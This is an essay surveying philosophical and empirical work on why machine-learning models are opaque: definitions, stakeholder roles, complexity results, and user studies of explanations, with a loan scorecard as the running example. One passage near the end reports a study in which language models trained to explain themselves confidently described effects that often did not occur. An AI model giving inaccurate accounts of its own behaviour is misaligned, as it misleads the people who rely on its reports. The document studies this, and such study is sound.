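It may be better to say that the expert in the example has replaced one process with another. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an error of half a per cent at 10 degrees and 57 per cent at 90 degrees. The original computation is as hard to follow as before. A clockmaker no longer needs it because he only cares about small swings, but someone who studies large swings still does.

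San Pedro does not try to measure the degrees. The share of relevant elements that an agent knows would not work as a measure, even for the scorecard. Suppose two applicants each know nine of the ten point values, but one is missing the value for question 2, on punctual payment, and the other the value for question 4, on time at the same address. There are 512 ways to answer the other nine questions, and the answer to question 2 decides the outcome in 285 of them, but the answer to question 4 in only 47. The share also changes whenever someone divides the process differently, which is Beisbart's dilemma again. Scoring people on new cases, as in the three-part test, avoids this problem, though the score then depends on which cases the tester picks.

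### One person's limits and everybody's

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes two ways in which opacity depends on the agent. First, individuals differ in what they know about a model and what they want from it, and often no common standard settles which elements they need to recognise as relevant. Second, any agent or population of agents can process only a limited amount of information, and only of certain kinds and up to a certain complexity.

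Essential opacity results from these general limits. Greif uses "essential" to mean that an agent has no realistic way to get past its limits, and warns against taking it to mean that the opacity lies in the process itself or would exist in every possible world.

People who mix up the two kinds of dependence can easily talk past each other. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the opacity of large language models. One reader commented that he doesn't know how his car, phone or refrigerator works either. Another replied that personal ignorance doesn't matter, because the question is whether the relevant experts can work out why a device failed. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances.

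On Humphreys's definition, the refrigerator is opaque to the first reader, but a repair course would change that. No such course exists for a language model, if Schliesser is right that neither users nor engineers can currently survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output. Schliesser adds that a running instance of Claude Opus 4.8 also seems to lack insight into its own machinery, so being a machine does not help by itself.

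It therefore makes sense to call a network opaque without saying to whom, if this means "opaque to people in general". But what people can do depends on what they are allowed to use. Beisbart raises the possibility that the agent is now often a person together with a computer, and leaves open what opacity would mean for such a pair. Humphreys's definition allows for such agents, and an agent with a different nature may have different limits.

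### The same model, different questions

Even people with the same abilities may need to know different things. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. One person can have several, as when a judge both consults a program about bail and makes the decision. The table applies these roles to loans.

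| Role | In the loan case | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside firm | How to make the system perform better |
| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | Which data to enter, and how to answer questions about the output |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide how to use the output | Whether it supports good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused her, and what would lower her risk score |
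| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose records trained the system | How their records affect other people's results |
| Examiners | Regulators or an ombudsman | Whether past decisions were proper |

An earlier applicant who asks the lender to delete her record may want to know whether this will change anything. That depends on how the system uses past records, which would hardly matter to the refused applicant. If the system compares each new form with stored old ones, the deletion takes effect at once. If it is a neural network, the weights stay the same until the lender retrains it.

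Examiners often investigate past decisions, so the lender must either have stored each decision with its explanation or be able to reproduce both exactly. An examiner who wants to try what-if cases needs the system to respond as it would have on the day of the decision, which may be very expensive for the lender if the model keeps learning.

These interests can also conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that she will use this knowledge to game the system. The lender may then want to avoid making the model intelligible to her.

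A person's role does not determine what they can understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing people who deal with such models, criticises earlier schemes for conflating expertise with needs. It describes the two separately because an auditor may want detail about single cases and features, as a developer does, but lack the developer's training. A model can then be intelligible to the developer and opaque to the auditor, even though both ask the same question about it.

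Conversely, two people can both be able to read an explanation but have different questions. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of how much each input contributed to an output, and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual standards for such charts, including faithfulness, concern how the chart relates to the model, so a chart can meet them all without answering the regulator's question. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, a study of industry practice, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) likewise found that interpretability depends on people's roles in their organisation, and that the people involved negotiate it among themselves.

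Zhou and Danks, who group people by their goals rather than their jobs, give the example of a face-recognition system. A person the system has identified needs to know which aspects of her appearance, the surroundings and the camera led to the identification, but not which learning algorithm or training data the developers used.

The most striking case seems to be the vision scientists in Facchini and Termine, who find neural networks more transparent than systems of explicit rules. But these scientists want to understand the brain, and they may still be unable to say why a network labelled a particular cat as a dog. The example shows that purpose affects how well a model explains something else, but it is weaker evidence about the opacity of the model itself. In a better example from Facchini and Termine, a biologist who uses a program to predict cancer may need only a general description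 of the functions it computes, while a computer scientist who has to check the training procedure may need to know the algorithms, the code and even the hardware.

### Does this make opacity arbitrary?

Beisbart worries that if relevance depends on an agent's projects, opacity would depend on arbitrary interests. Many processes would stop being opaque to someone simply because she did not care about them.

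A person's interests help to select the question about a model, but they don't affect whether she could answer it. Suppose the question is why a bank's network refused an application. The network is opaque to the applicant in that respect if she would have difficulty finding the right answer. It is just as opaque to her if she doesn't try to find out and goes to another bank instead.

Someone still has to choose the question. Zhou and Danks argue that people's goals fall into a small number of groups, so there are only a few kinds of intelligibility. This makes the subject easier to handle but doesn't fully answer the worry, because a short list can be as arbitrary as a long one. They also say their list may be incomplete.

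A better reply is that many people are not free to choose their question. An auditor who has to find out whether a lender treats some applicants unfairly cannot make the lender's model intelligible for that job by deciding to care only about its average accuracy. Beisbart likewise bases his question on what simulations are for. Scientists run them to learn outcomes, so he asks whether they can understand why those outcomes arose.

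However, a company could mislead applicants by truthfully calling its model intelligible when it means only that its own engineers can understand it, or that someone can answer a very easy question about it. An applicant should ask who can understand the model and what they can explain about it.

### Can something be opaque without being opaque to someone?

Alvarado objects to accounts that trace opacity to the agent, whether to a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow good practice or, as Humphreys does, the agent's nature. He claims that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from agents' limitations or respond to changes in those limitations, so the limitations cannot explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

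Software has a feature that might support him. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that programs contain so many conditional instructions, which do different things depending on some condition, that the number of possible paths limits the standard ways of correcting errors. A program with 300 independent yes/no branches has 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Neither better-trained testers nor much faster machines could test them all.

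A program with many paths is not always opaque. A scorecard with 300 questions could be filled out in just as many ways, and people could still understand it one question at a time. The number of paths is an obstacle only for someone who has to check each path separately, perhaps because the branches affect one another.

A lost record may be a purer case for Alvarado. Suppose the lender's program settles borderline applications with a random number drawn from electrical noise and does not store the number. Afterwards nobody, however clever, can find out which number decided a given case. Schliesser has a similar worry about language models, which have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. After a failure, investigators may be unable to tell which prompt or internal state produced the output.

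Neither case refutes the view that opacity is a relation, because a process that is opaque to everyone is still opaque *to* them. In the notation above, "agent-neutral" would mean that for every *X* there is some member of *E* that *X* does not know. Nobody can lift a 500-kilogram stone by hand, and we explain this by the stone's weight, but "too heavy" is still relative to the lifter, since a crane could lift it. Similarly, someone who had read the random number at the time would have known why the lender refused the application. To refute the relational view, Alvarado would need an example of something that is opaque, but not to any actual or possible agent. It is hard to see what that could mean, since opacity is a failure to know or understand, and only agents can know or understand things.

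When the same applicant can follow the scorecard but not the network, the difference must come from the models. But when a child can't follow the scorecard because she can't add, the difficulty comes from the child. Opacity therefore can't always be attributed to the agent or always to the model.

Humphreys's basic definition still holds, because it does not specify what causes the agent's ignorance. His definition of essential opacity is more open to challenge, because it mentions the agent's nature. Human nature is the same whether people are studying a scorecard or a network, so it cannot by itself explain why they can understand the scorecard but not the network. The network's features must be part of the explanation.

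This affects what anyone should do about opacity. Beisbart reports that Newman, another philosopher in the debate, thinks developers can avoid opacity in simulations by building the software properly. That may not work for every simulation, but when the opacity comes from the model, the model is the right thing to change. If a lender wants applicants to understand its decisions, replacing its neural network with a scorecard will help them more than teaching them about neural networks.

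## What makes a model too complex to grasp?

Replacing a neural network with a scorecard helps people only if the scorecard lacks whatever made the network hard to understand. The three main candidates are that a model takes too many steps to reach its output, that its parts affect one another in too many ways, and that its parts match no concept people have. From here on, we assume that nobody hides anything about the model from the person studying it, so only grasp is at issue.

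### Too many steps

A language model is a neural network that writes text one word fragment at a time. If it has one billion weights, the computer produces each fragment by multiplying each weight by a number from the previous layer and adding the result to a running total, which takes roughly two billion operations. A person doing one operation per second nonstop would need about 63 years to produce one fragment, and more than 1,200 years to produce a sentence of 20 fragments. At the same speed, the ten-question scorecard takes less than half a minute.

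Humphreys described simulations as computing too fast for people to follow. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the problem, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow live, yet anyone can read its code and log afterwards. But reading a long program's log line by line could take more than a lifetime.

A thousand clerks sharing the work could compute the word fragment in about 23 days. Like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, they would know every step but might still not know why the model chose that fragment. As Creel points out, they might not see how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

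Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, separates three things that people may want from a transparent model:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the procedure that trains the model.

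The billion-weight network fails simulatability, but a model can pass one of Lipton's tests and fail another. If the lender added an eleventh question, "Is the applicant's rating from another company above 0.7?", and nobody could explain the rating, applicants could still add up their points, but the scorecard would no longer be decomposable. The linear model that Weld and Bansal discuss, with thousands of word weights, is decomposable but has too many weights to simulate. An engineer may know exactly how training adjusts a network's weights without knowing what rule the finished weights implement.

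Creel objects that following one calculation from input to output does not make a whole model transparent. A program may be incomprehensible when given any ordinary form but easy to follow when given a blank one, because it immediately prints an error message. People can't solve this by following every path, since the possible inputs may be endless, so they need to know how the parts fit together.

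### What small models have going for them

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) starts with models that people find easy to grasp and asks what makes them so. He focuses on a trained model's overall behaviour and considers its inner workings only where they help explain that behaviour.

A linear model adds up weighted inputs, as the scorecard does. The reader can see from each weight how much its input counts, and can consider the inputs one at a time. A given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. For example, having a guarantor adds five points to anyone's total, whatever their other answers. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to changes at one point therefore knows how it responds at every other point.

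A decision tree tests one condition, then another that depends on the first result, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. People grasp a tree from the top down, by seeing how its tests divide up the possible cases. They can't infer anything about the other branches from what happens in one.

Linear models and decision trees both become harder to understand as they grow. With thousands of inputs, people may lose their overall picture of a linear model even if they know how linear models work in general. For a tree, the number of questions matters more than the number of available inputs, because a reader can ignore any input the tree never uses. A tree with 20 questions on every path can have 2²⁰ branches, over a million. Without a limit on its size, a tree can fit any finite set of training data perfectly, however irregular the data are. Räz therefore thinks that only small trees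 are easy to understand.

Räz identifies four things that make a model's behaviour harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated effects of single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. Deep networks do badly on all four. He doubts that anyone can combine them into a single score, because a small decision tree may involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow.

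### Parts that affect one another

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a rule accepts red cylinders and blue boxes but rejects red boxes and blue cylinders. Whether it accepts a red object depends on the object's shape. This rule is easy to grasp because it has only two inputs. With ten questions, there are 45 possible interactions between pairs, 120 among groups of three, and 1,013 in all, counting groups of every size from two to ten. The scorecard's total involves no interactions, so ten numbers are enough to describe it.

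Some models limit interactions between inputs to keep people from losing track. A *generalised additive model* lets the effect of each input follow any smooth curve but only adds the effects together, so people can plot and read each curve separately. The pneumonia model that doctors could read was nearly a model of this kind. Another method, *multivariate adaptive regression splines*, allows larger interactions, but people can rearrange its formula to put the effects of single inputs first, then those of pairs, then those of groups of three. Räz notes that the model is much easier to interpret if its designers stop at pairs, since people can plot the effect of a pair as a surface.

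A deep network usually has no such limit. Its hidden units combine many inputs, and the units in later layers combine those combinations.

### Parts without a name

People could handle interactions better if they knew what was interacting. Every line of the scorecard concerns something familiar, such as owning a home. A hidden unit in a lender's network might instead compute 0.7 × (owns a home) − 0.4 × (has a guarantor) + 0.2 × (old bank account), and be active when the result exceeds 0.3. Checking all eight combinations shows that the unit is active for homeowners, except those with a guarantor but no old account. This group has no name, but anyone can learn to recognise its members in a minute.

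In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) argues that hidden units do not make a network opaque by themselves. Scientists often combine several quantities into one. For example, mass is the product of volume and density, and nobody finds a formula opaque because it mentions mass. If a hidden unit depends on so many inputs that nobody can work out what it means, Søgaard attributes the opacity to the number of inputs.

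This is convincing for the small unit above but less so for large ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. People would easily understand a unit that became active whenever the image showed a cat, even though it depends on all those numbers in a way nobody could write down. They can recognise cats, which on Strevens's account is what it takes to grasp the property. A unit that responded to an equally large combination of pixels for which people had no concept would be much harder to understand. A concept lets a person treat a large combination as one thing, so lacking one matters more as the combination gets larger.

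### Which properties of a network are to blame?

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data. The distinction parallels two ways a doctor may justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that the patient has the same symptoms as earlier patients who had cancer.

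He then considers five common properties of deep networks. To test whether a property is enough to cause opacity, he takes a small model that people already understand, adds the property and asks whether they would still understand it. He starts with small decision trees and *naive Bayes* classifiers, which treat each input as a separate piece of evidence and weigh it by how often it occurs with each outcome.

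| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: calculates with quantities, not just categories | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects are not simply proportional | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal parts have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learns from small batches of data in a certain order | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

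Søgaard uses a classifier of film reviews to argue that size can make a model too complex to grasp. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, people can understand that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, they soon contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind, even though the classifier still just weighs words. Size does not cause training-opacity in the same way, because each number in a naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that someone can compute from the data, however many numbers there are.

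Søgaard chains two simple rules to show that nonlinearity doesn't make a small model hard to grasp. If *x* is above 30, let *f* be 3*x* + 4, and otherwise let *f* be *x*. If *f* is above 15, the output is 4*f* + 3, and otherwise it is *x*. A reader can work out with little effort that the output is *x* up to 15, then 4*x* + 3 up to 30, and 12*x* + 19 beyond that. Longer chains are harder to grasp, but Søgaard again attributes this to size.

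The order of the training data is a separate problem. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples each moved the weights a little and nobody recorded their order. But this does not make its outputs harder to explain. A network's random starting values could, by chance, exactly match the weights another network acquired through training, and the two would then be equally easy or hard to understand.

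Søgaard proposes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he has not proved that size is the only cause. The number of parameters also seems the wrong measure of size. A scorecard with a million yes-or-no questions, each worth one point, that grants a loan if more than half the answers are "yes" has a million parameters, but a child could explain it. A rule that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) 50 times fits on one line, but is much harder to grasp. Small differences roughly double at each repetition, so a change in the fifteenth decimal place of the starting number can completely alter the result. Søgaard could reply that 50 repetitions are a kind of size too. The relevant size is then the length of the shortest faithful explanation that a person can follow, which the number of weights only roughly indicates.

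### Knowing the rule, the code or the run

Both of Søgaard's kinds of opacity concern the algorithm, the general rule for turning inputs into outputs. Creel calls knowledge of this rule *functional transparency*. She distinguishes it from *structural transparency*, knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, and *run transparency*, knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. She argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

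Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew which model they wanted to compute and ran it in two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists understood the algorithm but not everything the code did.

A neural network usually presents the opposite difficulty, because engineers know how the code runs but not what general rule the network has learned. With the weights, they can trace how a small network responds to a new image, one unit at a time. Programs that people write themselves can present a similar difficulty. Climate modellers join many smaller models of clouds, oceans and ice, and add local fixes that have no basis in theory but make the combined model work. A programmer may know every fix and still be unable to state the overall algorithm.

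Someone may know both the algorithm and the code and still be wrong about what happened in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the program would not reveal that the data had been corrupted.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, but her examples of run opacity seem to involve missing information more than complexity. An engineer who learned that a cosmic ray had flipped a certain bit would easily understand what went wrong.

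### What an explanation costs a computer

People are slow and forgetful, and computers can only partly make up for this by working out explanations for them. The limits come from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer certain questions about linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Like the scorecard, all these models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output.

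The applicant who scored 55 could ask the following:

- *What is the smallest number of answers I would have to change?* One, since any further "yes" would do.
- *What is the smallest set of my answers that guarantees a refusal, whatever the others are?* It consists of all five of her "no" answers. They cost her 45 points, and with any four of them she could still reach 60.
- *If I fix some answers, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a loan?* With only "no" to question 2 fixed, it is the 40 out of 512 counted earlier.

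Barceló and colleagues also considered the easier task of checking whether a given set of answers guarantees the decision. In the table, "feasible" means that some method always solves the problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Infeasible" means that no such method exists if certain standard assumptions of computer science hold. The best known of these is P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

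| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the decision | Feasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Smallest set of answers that guarantees it | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible, and harder than for trees |
| Does this set of answers guarantee it? | Feasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
| How many completions lead to a "yes"? | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible |

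The computer can find the smallest change for a linear model just by ranking the answers by how much changing each would help, then changing them in that order. This does not work for a network, because the effect of one change may depend on the others. The computer could try every possible form, but the number of forms doubles with each new question and soon becomes as unmanageable as the number of paths through Symons and Horner's programs.

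The results support the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than linear models or trees, but they do not rank those two against each other. Exact counting is infeasible for linear models in general, but a computer can approximate the count efficiently, and exact counting becomes feasible if the weights are small whole numbers, as on the scorecard. Barceló and colleagues show that for networks, the count cannot be approximated efficiently, and small whole-number weights do not make exact counting feasible. They also found that, for a restricted type of network and under a further assumption, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6.

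In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied similar questions about a network's inner workings rather than its behaviour. A *circuit* is a part of a network that accounts for some of its behaviour, and a researcher may want to find the smallest one that accounts for a given behaviour. They proved that many such searches are infeasible, often even when the researcher limits features such as the circuit's size or accepts an approximate answer, though some more modest searches are feasible.

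These results apply even to someone who has the complete model, so disclosing it would not help. But they are worst-case results, which show that no efficient method works for every network. Some efficient method may still work for most of the networks people train. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite such results.

Asking for the smallest explanation also makes the task harder. Finding the smallest set of answers that guarantees a decision is infeasible even for trees, but anyone can find a sufficient set by following the tree's questions down to the prediction. That set may contain more answers than necessary, but the applicant may not mind. Barceló and colleagues also note that they examined only explanations of single decisions, that their comparison depends on which questions one asks about the models, and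 that most definitions of interpretability refer to people. Even if a computer found the smallest sufficient set for a network, the result could be a list of 4,000 pixels that no one understands.

### Is complexity the main obstacle?

Greif observes that when people call a model opaque, they sometimes mean its computational elements and sometimes the model these elements belong to. He argues that the greater obstacle to understanding a computer model is usually that its computations alone do not determine which of its elements, if any, stand for something in the world, rather than how complicated those computations are.

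He contrasts computer models with a machine that the economist Bill Phillips described in 1950, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represents money moving through an economy. Phillips designed its parts and connections to correspond to parts of the economy and the relations between them. People can open a valve, watch the levels change and form a hypothesis about what a similar change would do to the economy, and they know what the hypothesis is about even if it is wrong.

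A digital computer can run a model of almost anything with the same few kinds of operation, so one cannot tell from an operation what it represents. Greif's example is the Monte Carlo method, which approximates an answer by drawing many random inputs. Physicists first used it in computer simulations to study the ignition of nuclear bombs, and statisticians now use it to update probabilities. This shared method does not imply that bombs and statistical inference share a mechanism. Someone could therefore understand every step of a Monte Carlo program without knowing what it models. Greif concludes that making the algorithms easier to follow may often be necessary for understanding a model, but is not enough.

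He adds that two neural networks can be built on similar principles and still differ in this respect. Some neuroscientists think that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. They design networks whose levels are meant to correspond to stages of processing in the brain. Engineers who design a network to label photographs usually intend no such correspondence.

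Greif is right about people who want a model to explain the world. The argument has less force for an auditor who only wants to know why a lender's network refused an application, because she can trace the refusal to a hidden unit whether or not the unit represents anything. Even when the goal is to explain the world, a model whose parts correspond to real things can still be too complex to follow. If Phillips had built a machine with a billion correctly labelled valves, economists would know what every part stood for and still be unable to follow what the machine did. But the labels would help them, just as the concept of a cat helps with an image, because people already have concepts for the familiar things that parts represent.

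### What better tools could change

Computers already carry out the steps for people, and better tools could also search for a smaller model that behaves almost like the original. Søgaard reports that one method removes 19 of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, though that would still leave 50,000 in a network with a million. He compares the task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page. The shorter summary is quicker to read but leaves more out, and an explanation of a network likewise tends to become less faithful as it gets shorter.

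Some rules have no short, completely faithful explanation for a tool to find. For the 1,024 possible loan forms, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for deciding which ones get a loan. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 binary digits, so at most one rule in about eight million has a description that short. Nearly all the others take about as much space to state as a complete list of decisions, which takes 1,024 digits. But trained networks learn from data that contain regularities, so they are not rules picked at random, and Søgaard notes that much smaller models can often summarise the behaviour of very large ones. Researchers have to find out by trying how well this works for a given network.

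Faster computers and better methods may answer many practical questions about networks, but they will not answer all of them efficiently unless the standard assumptions about computational complexity are false. Developers can make training less opaque by recording the order of the data, but they cannot recover that order for a finished network if nobody stored it. Even a full record would be far too long to read.

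Tools that look for human-readable parts in a network may help where people lack concepts, and people can learn new concepts, as they did with the odd group of homeowners. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that different ways of doing the analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour. Some methods also assume that each of the smallest parts does exactly one job, so they will report single-job parts even if the network has none.

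Looking inside a model will not remove what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, either, because that takes evidence about the world.

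## How much do people grasp when nothing is hidden from them?

If size and interactions make a model hard to grasp, people should have little trouble with a small linear model whose weights they can see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

### Two weights or eight

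Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some had a model that used two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's weights, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two-feature model was:

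price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom flat of 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. Participants saw $1 million because the researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000. After rounding, the two models gave the same predictions for all the ordinary flats, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on ten flats. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. People who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same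 results.

More access therefore went with less grasp, though the researchers only thought of this comparison after seeing the data. Overload is a plausible explanation. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and eight weights and a constant exceed that. One of the eight weights may also have confused people, because it lowered the price for every extra room.

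The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000, far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of how few people could live there. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. Those who didn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they underestimated its prediction. This false belief may have helped them choose a more sensible price themselves.

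The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the flat.

This result is a good reason not to fill a screen with weights, but it doesn't show that the visible model was less intelligible. A person can know exactly how the model arrives at $1.5 million and still not notice that the flat is strange. The researchers invented the flat after seeing from the weights that bathrooms counted for too much. They were looking for errors, while the participants were trying to price flats.

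### Explaining a neural network to students

In the house-price experiments, the whole model fitted on one screen. Nobody could usefully show participants all the weights of a large neural network, so experimenters usually show them an explanation of some outputs instead.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The explanations were for one network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

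Some earlier experiments had asked people to predict an output while showing them an explanation of that same output. This can give the answer away, since some explanations include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal used two tests that avoid this:

- In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
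- In the *counterfactual* test, students saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output.

The researchers chose the inputs so that the network was wrong as often as it was right, so a student who gave the correct answer to each question would do no better than chance at predicting the network's output. Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the incomes. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards, and how highly they rated the explanations of the income network.

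| Method | What students saw | Change, reviews | Change, incomes | Rating, incomes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights of a small linear model that imitates the network near one input | +1.0 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output very probably stays the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case, and the features that matter most | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
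| Decision boundary | A series of edits that ends by changing the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only the gain from LIME on incomes is clearly distinguishable from zero, and it could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test, Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points on altered inputs, again with wide uncertainty. Two of the twenty comparisons gave clear results, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation helped.

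The study also had no group that got a second try without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. But practice can't have helped much, since most of the changes are small. In the forward test, students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

One failure shows what the explanations left out. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the output changed to negative. The Anchor explanation was that sentences containing "bittersweet" are very likely to be rated positive. That may be true, but it doesn't cover sentences without the word. With explanations, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13. They had learned a sufficient condition for the original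 output, but they needed to know what the output depended on.

Other early studies had mixed results. According to the review in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a program would answer questions about it, but one study of text found some highlighting methods useful.

### When the model explains itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, and researchers have recently tested whether these explanations help anyone predict a model's other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about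 dolphins was right.

The test is harder to apply to longer texts. A reader who learns that a model's news summaries include the key event can predict that a summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but nobody could predict the summary's exact wording.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with people as well as machines. They used yes/no questions that take some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The human participants saw 50 questions with answers from GPT-4, a 2023 language model that the instructions called a "robot". Each question came with seven follow-up questions, made in different ways. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence and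 wrote down how they reached their guess. They did this with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

Hong and Roth report that the explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models acting as judges. Explanations the model wrote after answering raised a weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 16. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 30 and 15 points. The stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted better without explanations. The gains also depended on how the researchers made the follow-up questions, so figures from one set may not apply to another.

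These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but many people know the correct answers to the questions. Although Hong and Roth told participants to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own, someone who knows how fast cheetahs run can do well by assuming that the robot knows too. Everyone else can learn the speed from an explanation that mentions it. Participants may therefore have learned more about cheetahs than about GPT-4. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including as many wrong outputs as right ones.

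*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at unusual behaviour and mistakes, where general knowledge is less help, and finds that explanations are much less useful. Five language models tried to predict how two others, one small and one large, would respond to altered prompts. The two models' usual explanations did not help at all. After researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models confidently described effects that often did not occur.

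None of these predictors was a person, which is common in recent work because models are cheaper to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) goes further and trains a second model of the same design to predict the first one's outputs from highlighted inputs. The justification is that such prediction scores tend to agree with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is. But a model trained on thousands of highlighted examples is very different from a loan applicant who reads one. If the same explanation can help a weak language model and mislead a strong one, it is hard to know whether it would help or mislead an applicant.

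### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how a zip or a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. If explanations of models produce the same illusion, people will overstate how much they have grasped when asked whether an explanation helped them.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether the students got the next answer right. For the income network, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The results for the reviews were similar. Students gave the Composite explanations of the income network the second-highest rating, but these explanations raised their accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

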